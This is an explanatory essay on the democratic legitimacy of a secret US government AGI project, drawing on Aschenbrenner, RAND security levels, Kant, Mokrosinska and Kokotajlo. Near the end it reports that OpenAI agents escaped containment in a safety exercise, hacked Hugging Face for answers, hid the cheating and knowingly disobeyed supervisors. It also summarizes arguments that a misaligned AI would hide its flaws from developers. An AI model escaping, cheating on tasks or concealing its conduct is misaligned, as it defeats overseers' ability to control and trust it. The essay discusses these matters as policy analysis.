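# Whether a Secret National AGI Project Can Have Democratic Legitimacy

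## The proposals for a government AGI project and the question they raise

In a national AGI project, a government owns, runs or directs an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), either with its own staff or through companies. AGI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Since 2024, several writers, some officials and a commission that reports to the US Congress have proposed or predicted an American project, usually modeled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Much of the work would be classified, so the people inside the project could make decisions that reshape the economy, the military balance and government while the citizens they act for know little or nothing about those decisions. People disagree about whether such decisions could be democratically legitimate.

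### Model weights and classification

Today's AI systems consist of model weights, very large sets of numbers that companies produce by training the systems on data. Training a leading model takes huge data centers and months of work, but copying the finished weights takes only storage space. A spy who copies them has the system and needs only computers to run it, whereas a spy who stole the design of an atomic bomb still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, and the factories to make it.

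Governments protect information of this kind through classification, a legal system that restricts it to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. A clearance is an official finding, after a background investigation, that a person can be trusted with secrets up to a certain level. The United States has three levels (confidential, secret and top secret), based on how much harm a disclosure could do to national security. Need to know means that the person's work requires the particular information, so a top secret clearance alone does not give access to every top secret file. For the most sensitive programs, agencies add special access lists and confine the work to guarded rooms called SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities). Employees of private companies can also hold clearances, so an AI company could do classified work without becoming part of the government.

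### Who has proposed or predicted a project

The best-known prediction came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his book-length essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. In the chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, he forecast that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028 and that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, would follow by 2030. He expected the mood in Washington to change in 2026 or 2027, after frightening demonstrations of what AI could do or the discovery that China had infiltrated American laboratories. He wants the government in charge mainly because he thinks that startups cannot protect model weights from a determined foreign state and that no chief executive should command what Aschenbrenner considers a weapon. His main claim, however, which he calls descriptive, is that the government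 will step in whether or not anyone likes it.

Critics attacked both the forecast and its framing. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the prediction of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to the word "descriptive", arguing that a widely read prediction of a military contest over AI makes that contest more likely. The objection has some force, because the idea of a government AGI project moved from an essay to an official recommendation within months.

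That recommendation came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to report on the security side of relations with China. The commission's annual report urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The following spring, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) presented a year's work on how to set up and secure a national project. It started from the claim that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory.

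Energy Department officials took up the comparison in 2025, calling AI a new Manhattan Project. The phrase also referred to the department's own history, since it runs the national laboratories that grew out of the original project. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on November 24, 2025, joins 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the department's laboratories to apply AI to scientific problems, according to the government's page *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. By July 2026, agencies had committed over $5 billion to it across 278 research projects, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Though large, the program is more modest than the comparison suggests, because it is not an effort to build AGI.

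Not everyone who studies a national project favors one. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a project should happen and asks how to make it less dangerous if it does. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat a "US National Project" as one of four possible futures and judge it unacceptably dangerous. They would prefer that countries jointly build the means to halt advanced AI development.

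### What form a project could take

Literal nationalization would make the AI companies state property and their researchers public employees. Aschenbrenner thinks this is possible but does not expect it. He has in mind something closer to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. AI laboratories, cloud computing companies and the government would form a joint venture, perhaps under defense contracts, and the laboratories would merge into it more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner concedes that this arrangement would give private companies an unprecedented role in developing a weapon of mass destruction. Companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one.

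A president might be able to take control of AGI development without buying anything. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which the president can compel companies to accept national defense contracts and can control the distribution of essential materials and services. A government that used these powers to claim most of the advanced computing capacity could in effect stop anyone else from training a leading model, though the companies would nominally remain private. Lawyers dispute whether the act allows this in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

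The remaining possibility is a new state laboratory, like the one at Los Alamos that developed the atomic bomb, with government scientists working in government data centers. This would give officials the most direct control, but the laboratory would have to hire people away from the companies and obtain the chips the companies now have.

These forms differ in how much the public would see. A president would very probably need an act of Congress to seize the companies, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not take over the steel mills on his own authority. Congress could hardly pass such an act unnoticed. A set of defense contracts could grow piece by piece under the president's existing powers, with the important terms classified. Aschenbrenner thinks this form is the most likely, and it is also among the easiest to hide. However, he expects Congress to be involved,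 both because the project would require trillions of dollars and to provide checks and balances. He would also have the Senate confirm the project's key officials, to avoid repeating the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which the Roosevelt administration hid from nearly all of Congress and from the vice president.

### Where things stand in December 2026

AI has moved well past the systems that these documents describe. To show how fast AI was improving, Hastings-Woodhouse reported that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By September 2026 the best models had reached 94%, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026). Models now work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading laboratories and have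 solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Aschenbrenner expected AI to start automating software engineering widely in 2027 or 2028, which was, if anything, too late. Current systems still fall short of AGI as defined above, because human professionals do better at many long and varied jobs. But the leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they release, so the public cannot tell from the products on sale how close AGI is.

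No US government project to build AGI is publicly known. One could exist in secret, but it would be hard to hide for long. Barnett and Scher note that training a frontier model requires many thousands of advanced chips, which probably makes AI projects fairly visible to other countries for now.

Official names can make ordinary AI policy sound like an AGI project. In late September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. In federal usage, the phrase now covers ordinary AI. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, is a task force for coordinating federal policy, and building AGI is not among its stated tasks. It answers to the president and his chief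 of staff, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organizations and AI companies among the groups it will consult. Under its charter, it must plan for AI-enabled threats while preventing overregulation. Its report on risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027.

The choice of Clayton as leader still suggests a focus on national security. He is the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) reports that he has called super intelligence a national security issue and rejected a coordinated slowdown proposed by Anthropic's chief executive. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House the week before. The government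 also reviews some new models before release, under a framework whose details it has not published.

Politicians in both parties have meanwhile begun to take public ownership seriously. On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, saying, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) discusses the remark alongside similar arguments Senator Bernie Sanders had made days earlier and growing anger at AI companies among Trump's own supporters. One proposal was a "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic stayed out, according to *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026). The next month, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed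 a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea of a 5% stake in each leading AI company.

The government already held stakes in 40 companies by November 2026, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). The first, acquired in August 2025, was 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, and later ones were in critical minerals, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Since Trump's remark, the government does not appear to have bought shares in the three AI companies he named.

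A minority stake falls far short of a national AGI project, because a 5% owner receives part of the profits but does not decide what the laboratory trains or when it stops. Klaassen, however, describes the government's holdings as bids for control with no plan for exit, and a government that is both a shareholder and a major customer can press its wishes in ways an ordinary investor cannot. Some on the left want to nationalize the companies without taking minority stakes first. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a country cannot leave to oligarchs. Aschenbrenner, who otherwise has little in common with Ackerman, makes a similar argument about chief executives and the nuclear arsenal.

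Opponents doubt that AI is so exceptional. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, observed in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership, in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an online essay, offers electricity, steel and computing as counterexamples. Armies depend on all three, yet the government remains a customer, and often not the largest one. The comparison is imperfect because an AI model, unlike a power grid, can be stolen by copying a file, but it does show that military importance alone has not usually led to nationalization.

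### The right to decide and public acceptance

"Legitimacy" has two senses, and arguments about a secret project go wrong when they switch between them. In the first sense, a decision is legitimate if the government has the right to make it. In a democracy that right comes from the people governed, who must have authorized the decision, directly or through representatives, and must be able to hold the deciders to account. Social scientists more often use the word to mean that people accept the decision, which can be measured. A freely elected legislature can have the right to impose a tax that people hate, and a general who seizes power can be popular without having the right to rule. "Democratic legitimacy" here means the right to decide.

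People can't accept or reject a decision they have never heard of, so a lack of protest against a secret AGI project would not be evidence of approval. A survey showing that most people are content for the government to keep AGI research secret would be worth knowing about, but it would not authorize any particular thing the project did.

Aschenbrenner bases his case for government control on who has the right to decide. He argues that democracies have settled that elected governments command the military, and that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained that power for centuries. By contrast, he says, the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". This is a persuasive argument for preferring an elected government to a company's board. It leaves open whether the government still has the better claim when it acts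 in secret from voters, since several of those restraints then work less well.

### Three decisions inside one project

Whether a secret project can have democratic legitimacy may also depend on the kind of decision it makes. It could decide whether to build AGI, how to build it safely, and who controls it and benefits from it.

In calling for a race, the commission assumes that the country should build AGI. Barnett and Scher, who do not assume this, rate a national project as high-risk for loss of control of AI, war and the lock-in of a harmful political order, and low-risk only for misuse by outsiders. A country also faces this decision more than once. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to stay ready to abandon the goal if the evidence shows that they cannot reach it safely. That evidence would come largely from tests inside the project, and if the results were classified, outsiders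 would not know there was a reason to reconsider.

Safety decisions, such as which dangerous abilities to test for, what result should stop the work and who may order a pause, look more technical but also require political judgment. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block the training of new models. Aschenbrenner imagines a case such a board might face. Measurements of whether a system will behave as intended have become ambiguous, and a three-month delay would help to clarify them, but intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Experts can estimate the two dangers, but officials would have to decide how much risk to accept on behalf of everyone else, and in this example they would do so within days, on secret evidence.

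Control and benefit cover the chain of command, the uses the government would reserve for itself, and the distribution of the gains. Aschenbrenner would reserve military uses for the government, let companies pursue civilian ones once the initial dangers had passed, and offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up projects of their own. Barnett and Scher include authoritarian power grabs among the failures a national project would have to avoid. Discussion of public stakes in 2026 is almost entirely about the gains and hardly mentions the chain of command.

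A rival that stole the project's weights and training methods could use them. It could copy little from the decision to build AGI or to pay the profits into a public fund, although announcing such a decision might spur it to start its own project.

There are three competing views on whether a secret AGI project can be legitimate. The first is that secrecy has drawbacks but is needed to keep AGI out of hostile hands, and that elected officials with access to the secrets can decide on the public's behalf. The second is that decisions this large need open public deliberation first, and that supervision behind closed doors cannot replace it. The third is that a project's contents may stay secret if the public has openly decided what officials may hide, who may hide it and for how long.

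## The view that secrecy is a necessary cost of security

Defenders of a secret AGI project argue that a country that builds AGI in the open will in effect give it to hostile states, and that citizens would lose far more from this than from not knowing what their government is doing. They rarely claim that secrecy is good for democracy. Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for this view, mostly in the chapters *The Project* and *Lock Down the Labs* of *Situational Awareness*.

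### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner starts with military power, predicting that superintelligence will probably make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. His concerns include superhuman hacking, new biological weapons and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could use them.

A rival could get superintelligence by stealing either the model weights or what Aschenbrenner calls algorithmic secrets, the technical methods that make training work. He considers protecting the methods more urgent, because researchers discover them years before anyone trains an AGI. He estimates that the methods American laboratories develop on the way to AGI could be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more computing power. But he most fears the theft of weights for a model that can do AI research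 by itself. China could put copies to work immediately, and the American lead would vanish.

He therefore also sees secrecy as a safety measure. He argues that with a lead of one or two years, the United States could spend an extra six months, at the most dangerous point, making sure its systems behaved as intended, but that a lead of one or two months would be too short for this. He also expects that China might skip such precautions altogether. This argument challenges the view that openness is simply the safer policy.

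He then argues that only a state can keep out another state's spies. A government can investigate employees in depth, imprison people who leak, guard data centers like military bases and call on the National Security Agency, which specializes in intercepting other countries' communications and protecting its own. Aschenbrenner would have researchers work under constant monitoring in SCIFs, which are secure rooms for classified work. He cites one unnamed security expert's guess that China could probably steal the weights even after a private crash program to improve security, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%. Aschenbrenner admits that the US government's own security record is imperfect, and his examples of successful espionage include the theft of 22 million of its security clearance files.

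Finally, someone has to command the system, and Aschenbrenner argues that it should be an elected government rather than company boards. He warns that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. The executive would not need employees' help, since AI would have replaced most of them. He adds that Americans do not control nuclear weapons by letting several companies keep arsenals to balance one another. He calls his trust in courts, laws and military tradition a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who preferred long-established institutions to newly designed ones.

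Aschenbrenner wants to keep secrets from foreign governments and would inform Congress and have the Senate confirm key officials. This makes his position easier to defend than the wartime precedent. But he says little about these democratic safeguards, and one of his models conflicts with them. He suggests that an alliance of democracies might resemble the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill, without a vote in either country's legislature, secretly agreed to pool their atomic work and not to use the bomb against anyone without each other's consent.

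### How well companies protect their models

The claim that companies cannot keep out foreign spies is largely correct at present. Most people who discuss the subject use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND that drew on interviews with 32 experts. A company at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by the leading intelligence agencies, and level 5 should stop most of the few operations to which the strongest states give top priority. The RAND report judged that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies.

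The 2026 online essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly level 3. Its examples of recent lapses all come from Anthropic. In March the company accidentally revealed information about an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, and then exposed the source code of its programming tool. In April, on the day Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to a limited group, unauthorized users reached it through a contractor's access. Nobody reported a theft of weights, but these were ordinary mistakes, and a foreign intelligence service would try much harder to get in. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company must "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness, including against theft of its models.

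Attackers are also getting faster. The same essay reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026.

It is less clear whether companies could reach level 5 without a government. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the laboratories, wants them to have that option by 2028 or 2029. Its draft requirements, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assume an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. The weights would be kept in "enclaves", each occupying a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Hardware would physically limit how fast data could leave an enclave, so that an intruder who defeated every other defense still could not get out a file as large as the weights.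 Staffing may be the hardest part, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a company can vet its employees well enough or would need classified contracts or new legal powers.

All this supports government help with security, but it does not by itself show that the government must own or direct the work, since a private laboratory could accept cleared guards and NSA testers. A government might also fail to keep the work secure. Some experts RAND interviewed thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the strongest states, while others thought that level 3 measures would stop anyone. A national project would also inherit the industry's supply chain. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that existing components could carry Chinese sabotage into the national project's data centers, and that moving production to the United States would take years.

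*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, another online essay, argues that protecting against state attackers would also greatly slow both safety and capabilities research. Aschenbrenner thinks the slowdown is worthwhile because a country is better off working at 90% of its former speed and keeping its results than working at full speed and losing them to rivals.

### Survival as a democratic good

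In *Necessary Secrets* (2010), Gabriel Schoenfeld defends government secrecy on more general grounds. He calls self-preservation "the most fundamental business of democratic governance" and applies this to the Manhattan Project, where many workers did not know what they were making. As Mokrosinska (2022) explains in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, Schoenfeld considers the project's secrecy legitimate, despite the loss of public control, because American democracy depended on the project for its survival.

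Rulers have long claimed that they may break ordinary rules to save the state, a doctrine known as reason of state. Schoenfeld's version is more democratic than the traditional one because he treats the state's survival as necessary for citizens to govern themselves. Since a conquered people cannot vote out its rulers, citizens could reasonably give up some control now to avoid losing all of it later.

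Even the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that laws must be public, gave secret weapons research as an example of a possible exception. That exception fits part of an AGI project well, because officials can hardly publish a weapon's design and keep its advantage. But the project would also involve decisions about jobs, wealth and power at home, and Fuller's example gives much less support for keeping those secret.

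Schoenfeld's argument justifies a particular secret only if the country's survival is at stake and keeping that secret helps to protect it. Even if Aschenbrenner is right that survival is at stake, secrecy may help with some kinds of information but not others.

### What security requires, item by item

The table lists nine things a project might keep secret. The adversary is assumed to be a capable state with its own AI industry.

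| Item | What an adversary gains from disclosure | What citizens lose from concealment | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working copy of the system, from which it can remove the safeguards | Very little, since the numbers themselves tell voters nothing about policy | Very strong |
| Algorithmic methods | The ability to build better systems of its own, if it has the chips and engineers | Some scientific progress, and expert checks on official claims | Strong while the methods are new |
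| Defenses | A guide to the weak points | Assurance that the defenses work, unless outsiders can audit them | Strong for details, weak for a general description |
| Capability levels | Knowledge of what is possible and of how far behind it is | Warning that AGI is close or has arrived | Mixed |
| Safety results | Sometimes a way to attack or misuse the system, but little help in building one | Warning of danger, and grounds to demand a pause | Weak, except for usable attack methods |
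| Budget | A rough idea of the project's size, much of which it could estimate anyway | Control over public money | Weak for the total, stronger for detailed purchases |
| Chain of command | Names of people to bribe, hack or threaten | Knowledge of who can give the system orders, and of who can stop them | Weak for the structure, stronger for junior staff |
| Aims | Insight into American intentions, which could alarm or reassure it | The chance to accept or reject the project's purpose | Weak, except for war plans |
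| Existence | A reason to start or speed up its own project | The chance to ask any questions at all | Weak once chips and staff make the project visible |

Model weights are the clearest case for secrecy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls protecting them from the strongest adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security, and warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage. Yet companies that keep their weights secret already publish test scores and safety reports about the same models. Weights are also easier to contain than other information. RAND points out that they can fill terabytes, and that most people who work with them never need to read the whole file.

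Methods are much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to them after consulting 20 experts, and identified 44 ways in which they could leak. An important idea may fit into a few sentences, so an employee could reveal it in conversation at a party. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who steals weights can use one model immediately, while one who steals a method can use it in several generations of models, but only with enough chips, data and skilled engineers.

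This makes the table difficult to use as a policy. The highest protection for methods may require limits on the travel and communication of researchers, who are often the people who know about safety problems. It may be hard to forbid an engineer to discuss how a system was trained while leaving her free to warn that it deceives its testers. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel through which technical staff could raise such concerns, with someone else representing them to protect their anonymity. That would help the project's leaders hear bad news, but the public would still depend on those leaders to pass it on.

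A project could be more open about its defenses without giving much away. Level 4 on RAND's scale includes keeping sensitive details of the protections secret. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that developers publicly describe their security programs at a high level. A project can do both, just as a bank can announce that it has guards and alarms without publishing the guards' schedule.

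Whether to disclose how capable the systems are is harder to judge, because a rival can learn a lot just from knowing that something works. Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb was possible, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, as an idea that outsiders could notice and reproduce. But if officials conceal the systems' capabilities, citizens cannot know that it is time to argue about them. A statement that AI now does most of the project's research would give voters essential information while revealing few technical details to rivals. It might still frighten a rival into moving faster, unless the rival is already moving as fast as it can.

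To judge a project, citizens most need the safety results and the last three items in the table, and the security argument for secrecy is weakest for these same items. Keeping a project's existence a deep secret, one that outsiders do not even suspect, would be difficult in any case because of the number of chips it would need.

### Rivals may learn the secrets anyway

Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the usual example of successful secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, independently passed on information about the same design. When Truman told Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about the project, although most members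 of Congress did not. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design.

So for years the secrecy kept information from Congress more effectively than from the Soviet Union. The same could happen with an AGI project. If Chinese intelligence has penetrated every leading laboratory, as the report *America's Superintelligence Project* contends, the Chinese government would already know some of what the project hid from Americans.

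Aschenbrenner replies with a case in which secrecy did work. In the fall of 1940, the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could probably be used to slow neutrons in a reactor, which is necessary to sustain a chain reaction in natural uranium. Another physicist, Leo Szilard, urged him not to publish. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. A few months later in Heidelberg, Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Without Fermi's figures to correct the mistake, the German project turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner thinks this ultimately doomed the German bomb. He probably gives one measurement too much weight, since the German effort was small compared with the American one, but Fermi's silence may well have helped.

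However, Fermi and Szilard kept a single technical result secret, and they did so before the Manhattan Project existed. Their success is a good argument for keeping algorithmic methods secret, but it has little bearing on whether voters may know that a project exists or who runs it.

Defenders can also point out that imperfect secrecy still delays rivals. Even with the design, the Soviet Union took four years to find the uranium, build the reactors and make a bomb. Stolen weights require no such factories, so a leak today could do more damage than Fuchs did. That is a reason for officials to guard weights and methods more closely than Los Alamos guarded its designs, but not to conceal from citizens what a rival's spies have already reported.

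### Whether necessity has a limit

Mokrosinska, a political philosopher at Leiden University, objects to the argument from necessity itself. Citizens have a right to take part in decisions and hold officials to account, and such a right is supposed to hold even when violating it would bring benefits. Schoenfeld weighs that right against national survival. To do so without abandoning the right altogether, he needs a threshold for how grave a threat must be before citizens lose their claim to know and the government may act in secret.

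She objects that the threshold will not stay where it is. Sooner or later a threat arises that nobody foresaw when setting it, and in practice the government decides whether that threat is grave enough. If officials conclude that they cannot deal with it under the existing threshold, they lower the threshold, and the next threat can lead them to lower it again. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet, whom Mokrosinska cites, makes the same point about emergency laws. A legislature can list the emergencies that justify suspending normal rules, but a government can always respond that the latest emergency is serious enough to justify suspending the list.

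She gives the example of France, where the government took on emergency powers after the November 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris to search homes and put people under house arrest without a judge's approval. Two weeks later it used them against climate activists before a United Nations summit. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), an essay for the American Philosophical Association's blog, she also describes how the British government refused to release minutes of Cabinet discussions about the Iraq war. The law allowed the government to veto their release in "exceptional circumstances". The official responsible for information rights observed that the most significant Cabinet meetings would always seem exceptional, so the public might have to wait decades to see the minutes that mattered most. Decisions about AGI would very likely seem exceptional for the same reason.

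The atomic bomb project also shows that secrecy can continue after the threat that first justified it has ended. Fear of a German bomb drove the early work, but the project continued in secret after Germany surrendered in May 1945, with the aim of using the bomb against Japan. An AGI project might have no obvious end point. Aschenbrenner expects private companies to develop civilian uses "once the initial peril has passed", but the officials judging whether it had passed would be the ones who stood to lose power.

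Mokrosinska thinks that necessity can sometimes make a secret act permissible, and that a community may later have no reason to regret it, which she calls vindication. But in her view, necessity cannot give officials the authority to act. She leaves room for secrecy to be legitimate on some other basis.

Defenders of secrecy can fairly reply that democracies often rely on thresholds, and that some of them hold. Police may enter a house without a warrant if someone inside is in immediate danger, and courts have kept that exception narrow. So a threshold can hold when someone other than the person invoking it decides whether it has been met. The reply is weaker for a secret project, because a judge can hear evidence about a police search afterwards, while the evidence for an AGI emergency would be classified and would come largely from the project itself. Congress could still specify in advance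 which of the nine items officials may hide, and require a new vote to extend the list. The officials' authority to keep secrets would then come from that law, and they could not expand it by announcing a new emergency unless Congress and the courts let them.

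## The view that decisions about transformative AI need public deliberation

Advocates of public deliberation argue that even elected, well-meaning officials should not make decisions about transformative AI on their own. Transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the economy, military power and government on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, could commit everyone to arrangements that nobody can later undo. On this view, the people who will live under those arrangements are entitled to hear the reasons for them, dispute those reasons and change the outcome before officials commit the country. Closed hearings are not enough, because a representative who is barred from telling voters what she learned cannot explain her decision, and voters cannot judge her on it. The view allows some secrecy, since people can debate whether the country should build AGI without seeing model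 weights.

### Kant's publicity principle

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the rule behind it, is incompatible with being made public. One of his examples is a large state that wants to absorb a small neighbor whose land divides its territory. If the large state announced that it takes over small states in this position, they would unite against it and the plan would fail. Kant took the need for concealment as a sign of injustice. He did not think that every maxim that passes the test is right, since a state too strong for its neighbors to resist could announce its plan and carry it out anyway.

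The test also seems to count some innocent secrets as unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police raid on the local mafia, which would fail if the police announced the date beforehand. The police can pass the test by stating a more general rule, that they sometimes raid criminals without warning. But officials could then excuse almost any secret by describing it vaguely enough, and Kant did not say how general the rule should be.

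The philosopher David Luban suggested that when publicity would defeat a plan, this counts against the plan only if the people who would defeat it have, at least in part, good moral grounds for doing so. Mafiosi who would defeat a plan by going into hiding have no such grounds. In an AGI project, officials guard the weights because a hostile state would copy them, and that does not count against guarding them. But if officials hide the whole project because Congress would cut off its funding, the project fails the test, because legislators who refuse to fund a project they oppose are using a power that belongs to them.

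Philosophers disagree about whether the principle obliges officials to disclose anything. The hypothetical reading, which is closer to Kant's text, requires only that an ideal, rational public could know the rule. Officials can apply this test in their own heads and keep a great deal secret. Luban points out, however, that the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to make publicity more likely. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, took nearly the opposite view from Kant. He thought that secrecy could make right an action that would be wrong if done openly, and that people who believed this should mostly keep it to themselves.

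The hypothetical reading is too weak for an AGI project, because officials who already wanted to build AGI would be likely to imagine the public approving their plan. Some writers seek a compromise in second-order publicity, meaning open debate about what may stay secret. Deliberative democrats want actual citizens to debate the decision itself.

### Reasons that citizens can examine

In *What Deliberative Democracy Means* (2004), the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson describe a form of government in which citizens and their representatives justify decisions to one another. They must give reasons that others can understand and that people seeking fair terms of cooperation could accept. Their decisions are binding for a time but remain open to challenge. A vote alone does not meet this standard, because a majority can impose its will without justifying it.

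Supporters of this view give two grounds for requiring public deliberation. The first is that officials make mistakes, and are more likely to find them if they have to defend their decisions to critics. The second, which would hold even if officials never erred, is that a government that announces a correct policy without explaining it treats citizens as objects to manage rather than as people who take part in governing. Staszewski (2009) similarly argues in *Reason-Giving and Accountability* that a policy is democratically legitimate to the extent that public officials can support it with explanations that citizens with very different interests could reasonably accept. By this standard, winning an election does not make everything an official later does legitimate.

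Gutmann and Thompson allow citizens to rely on experts, since citizens cannot check everything themselves, but they set two conditions. The experts must explain the basis of their conclusions in terms citizens can follow, and citizens need some independent reason to trust them, such as a good record or a system in which rival experts check one another. A secret AGI project would have difficulty meeting both conditions. Its staff would have no record of building AGI safely, and any rival experts would need the project's permission to see the evidence.

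Gutmann and Thompson also think secret evidence can be acceptable if officials give good reasons for keeping it secret and people can challenge it later. They discuss the Bush administration's use of secret intelligence to argue for invading Iraq. Critics challenged that evidence after the invasion, and the case for war turned out to be weak. Gutmann and Thompson say an earlier challenge would have been better. The timing could matter more for AGI, because officials cannot recall a system that has already escaped human control.

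### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, applies these concerns to AI in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He predicts that few people would know about AGI at first. He guessed that companies at the time typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competition and officials who might shut them down. AGI would also make secrecy easier by doing research that would otherwise require many employees, any of whom might talk.

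Perhaps a few dozen people would then have to find out whether the AI was aligned, meaning that it had the goals its developers intended. A similarly small group of company executives and executive-branch officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo recalls that some Manhattan Project physicists feared the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and that their colleagues did calculations and concluded it was safe. He expects equally high-stakes disputes inside an AGI project, but with fewer calculations, because no known laws predict what goals a system will acquire in training. Outside experts could help, but the White House would invite few because each might leak information.

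Some flaws would lead an AI to prevent its developers from noticing and fixing them. Once the AI was more capable than its developers and had wide access to their systems, a single such flaw could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo concludes that secret development would most likely produce a misaligned system that the people in charge believe to be aligned.

Kokotajlo then considers what would happen if the system did what they wanted. A tiny group would have unprecedented power, which it could use to take over the government. He hopes its members would share their power, but thinks even well-meaning people would be tempted to keep it. For example, they might fear prosecution for risks they had taken earlier and ask the AI how to avoid a trial. Employees who spoke out might not help much, because a president who already knew the secret would probably see them as traitors.

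Later events have strengthened the safety half of this argument. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The case shows that insiders can miss concealed misbehavior. Kokotajlo's argument also requires that outsiders would have found it sooner, which the case does not show, although his proposals would let many more people look.

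Under those proposals, the weights would stay secret. Once a company's systems passed certain thresholds, it would publish how well its best internal models performed. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to study them. The company would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public. Its employees could criticize the safety case publicly without asking permission. Kokotajlo estimates these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the systems, though he says he is less sure of the measures than of the problem.

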